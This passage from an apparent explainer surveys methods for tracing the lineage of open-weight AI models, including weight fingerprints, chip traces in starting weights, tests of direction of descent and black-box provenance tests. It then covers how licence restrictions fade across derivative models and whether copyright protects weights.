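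The investigator also has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool the grandparents of AlphaMonarch-7B but not its real parent, Monarch, it assigned a share of 0.44 to one of them. When the list included Monarch, the tool correctly assigned everything to it. An investigator who has never heard of Cedar could get equally misleading shares for Dogwood.

### Traces of the chips

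A model's random initialization can leave lasting traces besides the order of its units. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that even untrained models have small biases in their predictions, which depend on the random seed and persist through training. They argue that other fingerprints become unreliable across large-scale pretraining because those fingerprints measure features that form only after substantial training. Llemma is not a counterexample, since its developers started from a finished model.

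Some of a model's random starting weights can also survive training almost unchanged. A model's vocabulary may include tokens that never occur in its training data, and training barely alters the weights for those tokens. In November 2026, the nonprofit Unemployment Labs used such weights to infer which kind of chip had generated the starting weights of Chinese open-weight models. Developers give no public indication of which chips they used to train more than 40% of models, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*.

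The method depends on how a graphics chip fills a large table with random numbers. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that the chip divides the work among parallel threads, each with its own sequence of numbers determined by the seed. With four threads, the first one fills positions 1, 5 and 9; with three, it fills positions 1, 4 and 7. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on a chip with a different number of threads. Nvidia's chips use 2,048 threads for each of their processing units in this task:

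| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 SXM, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | 152 | 311,296 |

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, describes a search through about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout. The search identified Blackwell chips for six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Exporting these chips to China requires an American licence. In a search of that size, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations (sigma) above the average. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also agreed with the developers' statements for all 24 models whose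 hardware was public.

DePue then repeated the first step of training on real chips. SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026) reports that for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows almost exactly, while a Hopper H100 reproduced none. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

The same remnants can help show whether two models share an origin. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests that it may be K3 with further training. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights were initialized on Hopper chips, but a small part matches Blackwell, which suggests that Moonshot added a new component to an older model. A shared seed is weaker evidence than shared trained weights because two developers can choose the same seed independently.

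The study identifies the hardware that created the starting weights, but a developer could then have trained the model on other chips. AMD's MI300X, which is also subject to export restrictions, can produce the same arrangements if someone configures it in an unusual way. Unemployment Labs ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values for which Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results. Nvidia's result matched in 363 cases and AMD's in none. For the other five models, it considers AMD very unlikely but has not ruled it out. The weights also don't show where the chips were. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems in data centres abroad, so even identifying the chip with certainty would not prove that anyone broke export law.

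## Finding the direction of descent and deciding how much proof is enough

Comparing weights can show almost beyond doubt that Briar and Aspen have a common origin, but not that Briar came from Aspen, because the distance and correlation between two models are the same in either direction. An investigator who doesn't know about Aspen could easily mistake Briar for the parent of its sibling Cedar.

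The direction of descent matters because flaws and licence duties pass from parent to child. A flaw that the hospital introduced into Briar can reach Dogwood and Elm, but not Aspen. Upload dates often show the direction, since no model can descend from one that didn't exist yet. But a developer may keep a model private for months before releasing it, and anyone can upload an old model again under a new name. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer the direction from the models themselves.

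### Outliers among the weights

Suppose someone fine-tunes Briar to translate news and calls the result Gorse. Aspen, Briar and Gorse are then three generations in a line. In their 2024 study, Horwitz and colleagues start by measuring the distance between the weights of each pair of models. Aspen and Gorse are two steps apart, so their distance should be the largest. In a test family of 21 models, the correlation between distance and number of steps was 0.99. Linking the closest pairs gives the chain Aspen–Briar–Gorse, but either end could be the root.

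For models made with adapters, the researchers measure the rank of the difference between two tables instead of the distance. A rank-eight adapter changes a table by a correction of rank eight at most. Two models made from the same parent with separate rank-eight adapters can differ by a rank of 16, so a model looks closer to its parent than to its sibling.

To find the direction, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

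kurtosis = average of (w − m)⁴ / [average of (w − m)²]²

Here w is a weight and m is the average weight. For the five weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the kurtosis is 6.8 / 4 = 1.7. Changing the outer two to −4 and 4 raises it to 102.8 / 46.24, or about 2.2. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily during broad pretraining and falls during narrow fine-tuning, perhaps because a narrow task needs less variety in the weights. Aspen should therefore have the highest kurtosis of the three, which makes it the root.

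For larger families, every possible parent-child link gets a score equal to the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if their kurtosis indicates the opposite direction of descent. An algorithm then chooses one parent for each model except the root, so that the total score is as low as possible and no model is its own ancestor. The result is a minimum directed spanning tree.

In four collections of 105 image classifiers, each with five roots, the method got between 83% and 100% of the links right, including their direction. It did worst on the collection that mixed adapters with full fine-tuning. On five versions of Stable Diffusion it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 below version 1.3 instead of beside it.

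The auditor has to know in advance whether each model's training was broad or narrow. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers reversed the kurtosis rule because each version continued general training. It isn't obvious which rule would suit a model like Llemma, whose further training was specialised but very large. The method also allows only one parent per model, so it can't represent Dogwood, which has more than one.

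The method works much less well on language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16 model families. The kurtosis rule gave the right direction for 74.4% of known parent–child pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the full method found the root in only three families.

### A third model as a witness

Li and colleagues propose comparing the pair with a third member of the family, which they call a witness. Separate rounds of fine-tuning usually move the weights in unrelated directions, so the weight changes from a parent to two of its children point different ways. But the changes from one child to its parent and to its sibling point partly the same way, because both include reversing that child's fine-tuning.

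Take a toy model with two weights, and suppose that fine-tuning changes them by (4, 0) in Briar and by (0, 3) in Cedar. Seen from Aspen, the two routes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Seen from Briar, Aspen lies at (−4, 0) and Cedar at (−4, 3):

cosine = [(−4) × (−4) + 0 × 3] / (4 × 5) = 16 / 20 = 0.8

The rule picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent, which correctly gives Aspen. Li and colleagues prove that the rule works whenever ρ < λ/2. Here ρ is the cosine between the two fine-tuning changes, and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The rule can therefore fail if the child has changed much less than the witness, or if two developers trained on such similar data that their changes point the same way.

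On 176 language models, the rule was right in 95.3% of 1,542 comparisons with a single witness. The condition did not hold in any of the 73 errors. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the accuracy to 99.4%, and a variant that compares only the main directions of change found the root of all 16 families. These figures measure agreement with the parentage declared on Hugging Face, and most of the models were one step from the root.

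Distinguishing a parent from a sibling is harder. With Aspen as the witness, the cosines for Briar and Cedar are 0.8 and 0.6. Both are high, whereas a parent and child should give one high value and one low. Li and colleagues had to learn the cutoff between low and high from other families. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two kinds of pair) was 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

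The root rule also fails when the parent is missing from the set, because it always picks a member of the set. Without Aspen, it will pick one of Aspen's descendants. High cosines for every candidate would suggest that the real root is missing.

### Descent from probabilities

Both of these methods need the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that a model assigns to given texts, which some online services return. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a child model inherits the increase from its parent.

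The investigator gives each model examples of every task used anywhere in the family, and calculates how the average log-probability changes from a candidate parent to the suspect. If the candidate is the true parent, only the task from the last step should improve. The score is therefore the largest change minus whichever is greater, the second-largest change or the size of the lowest one. With invented numbers for Gorse:

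| Candidate parent | Change on medical text | Change on code | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briar | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aspen | +0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cedar | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0.1 |

Briar scores highest. If the investigator tries Gorse as the parent of Briar, translation gets worse by 0.5 and the score is −0.5, so the score depends on direction. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

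Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small families to test this. With the original training examples, the method identified the right parent for 74.0% of the models. With other examples of the same kind, it was right for 55.8%. Always naming the root as the parent would have been right for 31.7%. On families built from a model with eight billion parameters, the method was right for only 23.3% without the original examples, which was worse than always naming the root.

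An outside investigator will seldom have the original examples. The method also requires a complete list of tasks and every member of the family, and the main results assume a known root. Under those conditions, comparing the weights is far more useful. Linking the models with the closest weights recovered every link in these families, and anyone who knows the root can then find the direction of descent by pointing each link away from it.

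### Models behind an interface

Many companies that sell access to a model return only text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They give two models unfinished sentences with no obvious continuation and count how often both choose the same next token.

Suppose that a suspect and its alleged parent agree on 620 of 1,000 prompts. This figure means little without knowing how often unrelated models agree, so the investigator also compares the suspect with several control models that are clearly not its ancestors. If the closest control agrees with the suspect on 540 prompts, the standard test for two proportions gives:

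z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 1000) ≈ 3.6

The p-value is about 0.00015. The alleged parent has to beat every control, and the cutoffs become stricter as the number of controls grows. With ten controls, the strictest cutoff is 0.05 / 10 = 0.005.

In trials with more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its matches were correct. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Nikolić and colleagues point out that two medical models may answer alike because their developers used similar data. Poor controls can also mislead. If the investigator judges a programming model against general-purpose ones, ordinary resemblance between programming models will look like descent.

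The results also depend on how a company serves its model, since chat services usually wrap the user's text in a template. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured how often the next-token test scored a related pair above an unrelated one. It did so 98.8% of the time when every model received plain text, but only 55.6% of the time, little better than chance, when each received its recommended format.

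Stemma, their own test, uses multiple-choice questions that the alleged parent gets wrong. The investigator needs the parent's internal scores to choose the questions, but needs only text output from the suspected descendant. A question qualifies if the parent gives the same wrong answer by a clear margin regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers, just as they are better evidence of copying in an exam. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent 39 times, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so 10 times. On 40 random questions, they matched the parent 32 and 21 times, respectively.

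Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs. The related pairs included distilled models, so a match does not show that anyone copied weights. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the company whose model is being tested isn't trying to evade the test. A company that knew which public question set they used could train its model to answer those questions differently.

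### Candidate sets with a guarantee

An investigator may have a pool of possible parents instead of one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, describe a procedure for this:

1. Measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's.
2. Test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally close.
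3. If so, move it from the pool to the set of likely sources and repeat. If not, stop.

In one experiment with 50 candidates, two of them real ancestors, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. If the investigator accepts a 5% risk of error, the set is also mathematically guaranteed to contain every true source with a probability of at least 95% as the number of prompts grows without limit.

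The guarantee applies to "true" sources, which the proof defines as the candidates whose behaviour is closest to the suspect's. The proof doesn't connect closeness with descent. If the suspect is Briar and the pool contains Cedar but not Aspen, Cedar may well be the closest candidate, and a set containing only Cedar would then satisfy the guarantee. A grandparent usually resembles the suspect less than a parent does, so the proof doesn't strictly cover grandparents, although the experiments often found them. The guarantee also limits only the risk of missing a source, not the risk of including a model that isn't one.

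Qiu and colleagues suggest using the first-round p-value as a score for non-infringement. That would be risky, because a high value means only that no candidate in the pool stood out, which can also happen when the real parent is missing.

### The Nemotron test

Nvidia's Nemotron models can be used to check such methods because Nvidia documents which of them started from Qwen's weights. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues described earlier, Qwen models made up a larger share of the Qwen-based models' nearest neighbours than chance would predict, both by behaviour (28.1% against 14.9%) and by weights (20.9% against 12.0%). The behavioural figures cover the 100 nearest of 1,159 models in VAIL's catalogue, and the weight figures cover the 15 nearest of 184 in Cisco's.

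Qwen's popularity doesn't explain this, since Google's models had no more Qwen neighbours than chance would predict in either catalogue. Both methods also put the three Nemotron groups in the expected order, and when the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, they almost never got an order this clear. For groups of models, both kinds of evidence agree with the documented ancestry.

For a single model they are much less reliable, as the ranges within each group show:

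| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0–54% | 7–33% |
| Nvidia's own | 1–38% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 0–18% | 0% |

With 15 neighbours, a 7% share is one model and a 33% share is five. Qwen-based models had about three Qwen neighbours on average, compared with about two expected by chance. A model with three could have started from Qwen's weights or from Nvidia's own. In VAIL's catalogue, an investigator who traced every model with an above-average share of Qwen neighbours to Qwen would wrongly include at least five of the ten that Nvidia trained from scratch, and would miss at least one that did start from Qwen.

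Cisco writes that "similarity is evidence, not causal proof". The evidence here is weak mainly because counting neighbours measures resemblance to a whole family. Comparing one suspect directly with one alleged parent, as the permutation test on the order of hidden units does, can give far stronger evidence about that pair.

### One suspect and a thousand candidates

A search through many models creates a further problem. Suppose an investigator compares one suspect with 1,000 unrelated models and counts every p-value below 0.01 as a match. The expected number of false matches is:

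1,000 × 0.01 = 10

If an investigator makes 1,000 independent comparisons, each with a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

Adding the real parent to the pool doesn't help much. A test with Stemma's reported rates would find it 88% of the time, but would also match about ten unrelated models, so any one match would have only about an 8% chance of being the parent. Qiu and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. When a suspect had no parent in the pool, methods that tested candidates one at a time became less accurate as the pool grew.

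The simplest remedy is to divide the cutoff by the number of comparisons. Keeping the overall risk of a false match at 5% across 1,000 comparisons means counting a pair as a match only if its p-value is below 0.00005. Ordinary fine-tuned models easily meet this cutoff in the permutation test, where their p-values can be hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller.

Methods that rely on measured error rates have more difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a test's false-match rate is below 0.00005, researchers would need about 60,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches. Stemma's trial had 672 unrelated pairs. When Li and colleagues reran the next-token test on their own collection, it produced one false match in 2,400. That is a good result, but at that rate a search of 1,000 models would still have about a 34% chance of producing at least one false match.

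An investigator can also search with one set of prompts and then test only the best match with a fresh set. This removes matches that arose by chance with the first set. Neither remedy helps when two unrelated models really behave alike, because the resemblance will show up with any prompts.

### What an accuser should show

How much proof is enough depends on how the finding will be used. A security team tracing a flaw can reasonably inspect all ten or eleven models on such a list, since an unnecessary inspection wastes only time. A public accusation can harm an innocent developer, so it needs stronger proof. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst error their tool can make.

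An accuser should name the exact parent checkpoint and the operation that supposedly produced the suspect model. The claim that a model is "based on Qwen" is too vague to check. If two candidate parents fit equally well, the accuser should say so. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when two matches from one family have almost the same score, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B.

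Cisco's rules count two models as related only if there is official documentation of the parent and the operation, verification of the checkpoint, or authoritative analysis by a third party. Statistical similarity alone is not enough, even between weights. This standard seems too strict for a claim of common origin, since chance can't plausibly explain the lowest p-values from the permutation test. But it is sensible for a claim that one model is the parent of another, because similarity doesn't establish the direction of descent.

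The accuser should also explain the method, including the cutoff and the number of candidates searched. Readers most need the number of candidates, and a report that gives only the best of 1,000 comparisons omits it. The controls should be unrelated to the suspect model but otherwise as similar to it as possible, ideally with the same architecture and similar size and training data. Without such controls, a figure like the 0.927 in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu is hard to interpret.

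Other people need to be able to repeat the test, which requires the exact versions of both models, the code, any prompts and the raw scores, stored where the accuser can't quietly delete them. Bin Adil and Aamir publish their fingerprints so that anyone can recalculate the results offline. If a model is available only through an interface, the accuser should keep dated copies of the responses, because the company can replace the model at any time.

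Finally, the developer should have a chance to reply before publication. The developer may have a private licence, as Cursor had with Moonshot's partner, or both models may descend from a third. A developer who trained a model from scratch can also offer evidence that outsiders lack, such as training logs and early checkpoints, which should show no match with the alleged parent. Refusing to share them doesn't prove copying, since companies have other reasons to keep training records private.

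## What happens to licences and use restrictions down the chain

Suppose the laboratory that made Aspen forbids its use for surveillance. The hospital repeats the ban when it releases Briar, the hobbyist leaves it out when merging Briar into Dogwood, and whoever makes Elm releases it under an ordinary open-source licence. Elm's users won't learn of the ban unless they trace the model back to Briar or Aspen. Researchers have measured how often later releases omit restrictions in this way. Courts have barely begun to address whether the ban still binds Elm's users.

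### What licences require of descendants

Laufer and colleagues found that two permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, account for over 60% of the licences reported on the Hugging Face Hub. Both require little beyond keeping the licence text and copyright notices, and developers of descendant models can add stricter terms.

Under a copyleft licence, such as the GPL, anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same licence and add no restrictions. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the GPL and Apache are software licences with no clear meaning for models. For example, the GPL requires distributors to supply source code, but there is no agreement on what counts as the source code of a set of weights.

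Responsible-use licences permit most uses but list forbidden ones. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open-weight model whose RAIL-family licence prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation. The related OpenRAIL licences require developers to pass the restrictions on to users of any descendant model. Free-software advocates object that such limits contradict the freedom to run a program for any purpose, as *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) explains.

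Large companies often write their own licences. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, notes that these licences are increasingly customised. Meta's Llama 3 licence has special terms for companies with more than 700 million users, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). From version 3.1, the name of any model built on Llama must begin with "Llama". Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who distributes a descendant to give recipients a copy of the agreement.

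These duties can conflict in a merge. If Briar were under the GPL and Cedar under a responsible-use licence, the developer of Dogwood would have to pass on Cedar's restrictions, which the GPL forbids.

### How quickly restrictions disappear from view

Xu, Ye and colleagues traced use restrictions across the whole hub in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026). They collected 2,142,823 public repositories in October 2025 and recovered 1,033,781 parent-child links. Most uploaders leave the base_model field blank, so the researchers also looked for parents in the prose of model cards and in naming patterns such as the suffix "-GGUF".

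Xu and colleagues scored each licence's text to decide whether it restricts use. If a repository named a licence but didn't include the file, they used the licence's standard text. A reference to an acceptable-use policy adds 1 point. A serious harm, such as surveillance or malware, adds at least 1.5 points if it appears near words like "must not", and a milder one, such as spam or fraud, adds 0.4. A licence with 1 point or more counts as restrictive, so one that banned only spam and fraud would score 0.8 and not count. In a test on 200 licence texts, the rules correctly classified 81 of the 89 restrictive licences and 108 of the other 111.

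They then took the 1,916 roots with restrictive licences and followed their descendants, 133,812 models in all, for up to ten steps. To measure how restrictions fade, they calculated the share of descendants that still had a visible restriction at each distance. A curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps fits the results closely (R² = 0.98):

share with a visible restriction = 0.5^(steps / 1.31)

After one step, this gives a share of 0.5^0.763, or about 59%. The share is multiplied by the same factor at each further step, so it is about 35% after two steps and 20% after three. Elm is three steps from Aspen, so a model in its position would have about a one in five chance of showing any restriction.

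The curve counts any descendant with a restriction on use, even if its terms are quite different from its root's. It may also exaggerate the loss of restrictions, because some of the recovered links are probably false. When Xu and colleagues checked their program against GPT-5's reading of 417 repositories, it did well at finding real parents. But where GPT-5 found no parent, the program also found none in only 68.9% of cases. A false link from a restricted root to an unrelated MIT-licensed model would look like a lost restriction.

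### How many models an outsider can audit

Xu and colleagues also measured how many models have a public record good enough to establish which terms apply. This is a different quantity, because a model can be easy to audit and have no restrictions.

A model fails this test if its own licence or any ancestor's licence is unknown, because the ancestor might have come with terms that nobody can now see. So Elm fails if it states a licence but Dogwood doesn't. Some merges of restricted and unrestricted parents also fail. A model with a permissive label and an OpenRAIL ancestor passes, because an auditor can at least see the contradiction.

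Only 38% of models one step from a restricted root passed. The share rose above 50% at some points between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which no more than 20% of models pass, which was step seven.

The horizon depends on the cutoff. It is still seven steps with a cutoff of 10% and six with 30%, but only one with 40%, because the share falls below 40% after a single step. Few models are seven steps from a root, and more than half of the language models that Horwitz and colleagues examined were only one step away, so the 38% matters more in practice than the horizon.

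The 38% is not directly comparable with the 59% from the retention curve, even though a model that visibly repeats its parent's restriction should usually pass the audit. The 59% is a value on a fitted curve that counts every pairing of a restricted ancestor with a descendant, so the same model can appear several times. The audit counts each model once, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless.

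The audit's categories also have odd effects. Xu and colleagues class a licence as "unknown" if it neither restricts use nor appears on a list of permissive licences. A model with a clear GPL or non-commercial licence would therefore seem to fail. But a descendant of Gemma labelled MIT can pass with no contradiction flagged, because the audit checks only OpenRAIL licences for contradictions.

### Is the comparison with Python packages fair?

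Xu and colleagues argue that openness by itself doesn't cause this loss. For comparison, they used PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They started with packages under the GPL and similar licences and traced the packages that depend on them, directly or indirectly. They graded each licence on a scale from 1 for the GPL to 0 for permissive licences such as MIT.

| Steps from a GPL package | Packages | Average grade |
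|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,890 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 34,412 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 12,027 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2,594 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 524 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 80 | 0.78 |

The average falls and then levels off above zero. The jump at step six comes from only 80 packages. A fitted curve has a half-life of 6.74 steps, but it fits so badly (R² = 0.13) that the estimate is of little use.

The comparison is less fair than it looks. The average falls to 0.53 at the first step, at least as steep a drop as that in visible restrictions among models. Also, a model without a licence counts as a loss, whereas Xu and colleagues left out packages whose licence they couldn't identify. They consider such packages rare, but Jewitt and colleagues cite an estimate that 13.43% of PyPI packages have incomplete licence information.

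Python packages also differ from models in that they usually don't contain the packages they depend on. The installer fetches each dependency separately, along with its licence, so the package's developer doesn't need to repeat those terms. Briar, however, contains Aspen's altered weights, and Aspen's licence comes with them only if the hospital includes it.

A Python package may not work if its dependency list is wrong, so developers have a practical reason to keep the list accurate. Briar, by contrast, runs just as well if its card never mentions Aspen. The PyPI data therefore make it plausible that machine-readable links preserve a record of provenance, but they don't show that restrictions last five times as long in software.

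### What platform rules could change

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a hub could apply to models with unknown licences. Under the first, a model gets the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under the second, it gets its ancestors' terms only if they all agree. Under the third, mandatory declaration, every model the platform covers must end up with definite terms, which the simulation takes from the ancestors where possible. Otherwise, it marks the model as restricted.

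The table shows the average horizon, in steps, over 500 runs.

| Share of unknown licences covered | Strictest ancestor | Unanimous ancestors | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Filling in only some of the missing licences achieves little, because a single gap makes the licensing of every model below it ambiguous. If seven models in a row have unknown licences and the platform has an independent 75% chance of fixing each, it has about a 13% chance (0.75⁷) of fixing all seven.

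Inheritance also fails where no ancestor has stated any terms. Suppose the hobbyist had merged Briar with Hazel, a root whose developer never chose a licence. Hazel has no ancestors to inherit from, so its licence would stay unknown however strictly the platform applied the rule, and Dogwood would stay ambiguous as a result. At full coverage, the inheritance rules still move the horizon past 30 steps, but only because enough other models pass to keep the share above 20%.

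Mandatory declaration solves this problem partly by definition. The simulation marks Hazel as restricted and then counts its status as settled, although Hazel's developer never said it was restricted. On a real hub, the developer would probably have to choose from a list, and someone who picked MIT just to get past the form would improve the statistics as much as someone who answered carefully. The inheritance rules also assume that the platform has a record of each model's parents, which it often lacks.

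### Permissive labels without the licence text

Xu and colleagues treat a model's own terms as known if its metadata names a recognised licence. Jewitt and colleagues applied a stricter test to 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, checking whether each repository contained the licence text. Only 171 (4.2%) did, and 132 (3.2%) also had a copyright notice. By contrast, 91.9% of the GitHub applications in the same supply chains had a full licence text.

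Well-known developers did no better than others. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations on the hub, seven had both the licence text and a notice. One model without the licence text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 907 applications built on it.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that these omissions may put later use outside the licence, leaving users without permission. That risk seems small where the owner chose the label. A company that marks its own model Apache 2.0 would have trouble arguing that nobody had permission to use it, and anyone can look up the standard licence text. A missing copyright notice is harder to replace, because users may not know whom to credit. The risk is greatest where the person who chose the label had no right to do so, as might be true of Elm.

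Notices also get lost when developers use someone else's work. Jewitt and colleagues looked at datasets that had both the licence text and a notice, and found that the trained model kept the notice in 16 of 58 links between a dataset and a model (27.59%). With so few links, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 40%. The other 42 links are not necessarily breaches, since it is unclear whether a trained model has to carry its dataset's notice.

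Applications kept a model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. Many applications may have had no duty to keep it, because Jewitt and colleagues identified applications by code that loads a model, and a program that only downloads a model from the hub isn't redistributing it.

### Drift towards permissive terms

Some developers replace a restrictive licence instead of leaving it out. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. They arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of these changes. The Gemma licence comes first, followed by two Llama licences, while the GPL and a Creative Commons licence come last. In about 84% of the changes, the child's licence came later in this order than the parent's.

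Laufer and colleagues chose the order to fit the data, which inflates the 84% somewhat, but changes in random directions would have given a figure closer to 50%. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, since MIT comes before the Llama 3.3 licence in the order. But when derivatives replaced the Gemma licence, they most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's bans or the duty to pass them on.

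Laufer and colleagues found a change of licence in 15% of links, far below the 41% of visible restrictions lost at each step on Xu and colleagues' curve, but the two figures measure different things. The 15% figure includes many permissively licensed parents, whose children had no reason to change the licence, and apparently covers only pairs in which both models state one. Xu and colleagues also count restrictions that disappear because the child states no licence, and they found that missing information was the main reason audits failed in deeper generations.

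Merges give developers more opportunity to drop restrictions, since the parent models may have different terms. When some parents had restrictions and others didn't, 6.6% of the merged models got a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms had restrictions. The difference is small and may partly reflect the age of the models.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued. Habit may matter as much, since a developer who always publishes under MIT may never have read the parent model's licence.

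### Whether copyright protects weights

Copying a program normally requires the copyright owner's permission, and a software licence gives that permission on certain conditions. Someone who breaks a condition can face a copyright claim even if they never read the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court confirmed that the conditions in an open-source licence can be enforced through copyright. Other licence terms are only promises, which the owner has to enforce under contract law.

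Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this mechanism probably fails for weights. American copyright requires a human author, and although developers select the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual values. It also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are purely functional.

A reasonable argument for copyright in weights is that a compiled program is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, and copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a first version of the weights. One could also argue that developers control training closely enough to count as authors. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* takes that argument seriously in the European debate, but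 finds the objection about function harder to overcome. The code that runs a model probably has copyright protection, but this gives the owner little control, because users can run the same weights with other software.

In August 2026 there was still no settled precedent on copyright in weights, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The closest court decisions all concern slightly different issues.

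*AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2026. That left in place a ruling that a work made by AI alone can't be copyrighted. The ruling supports Henderson and Lemley's first argument, but it concerned an AI's output, and the Supreme Court doesn't endorse a decision by declining to review it.

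Britain's High Court ruled in November 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion are not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the judge's explanation that the weights don't store those pictures. The ruling doesn't decide whether Stability AI has rights of its own in the weights. Getty received permission in December to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Tobitt (2025).

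National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that a Chinese court protected a model's weights under unfair competition law, not copyright law. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' faces into cartoon characters, and a competitor launched a very similar effect less than two months later. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that the competitor had used the model's architecture and parameters without permission.

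The court compared the two models, considered whether the competitor could have had access to Douyin's, and then held the competitor's failure to prove independent development against it. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court included the ruling in a list of "typical cases" meant to guide other courts, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. The ruling shows that comparing parameters can help win a case. But Douyin hadn't released its model for others to build on, so it is unclear how a court would treat someone who downloads an open-weight model and ignores its terms.

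Some licences now try to cover every kind of right that might apply to a model. The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1 in May 2026, and TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that it grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law together. This reassures users that they have permission, whatever kind of right turns out to exist, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to restrict what users do.

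### Whether terms bind people who never saw them

Without copyright, an owner has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer who clicks "accept" before downloading Llama has probably agreed to Meta's terms, but someone who downloads a descendant from another account, with an MIT label and no mention of Meta, has not. Meta might have a claim against the developer who removed its terms, but that person may be a hobbyist with no money, and the claim wouldn't stop others from using the model.

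American law may block a contract claim even against someone who agreed to the licence. Federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright, and the appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley think restrictions on competition are the most likely to be overridden. These include bans on using a model's output to improve other models, like the Llama clause that may or may not apply to SmolLM3. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive because they protect the public instead of controlling copying.

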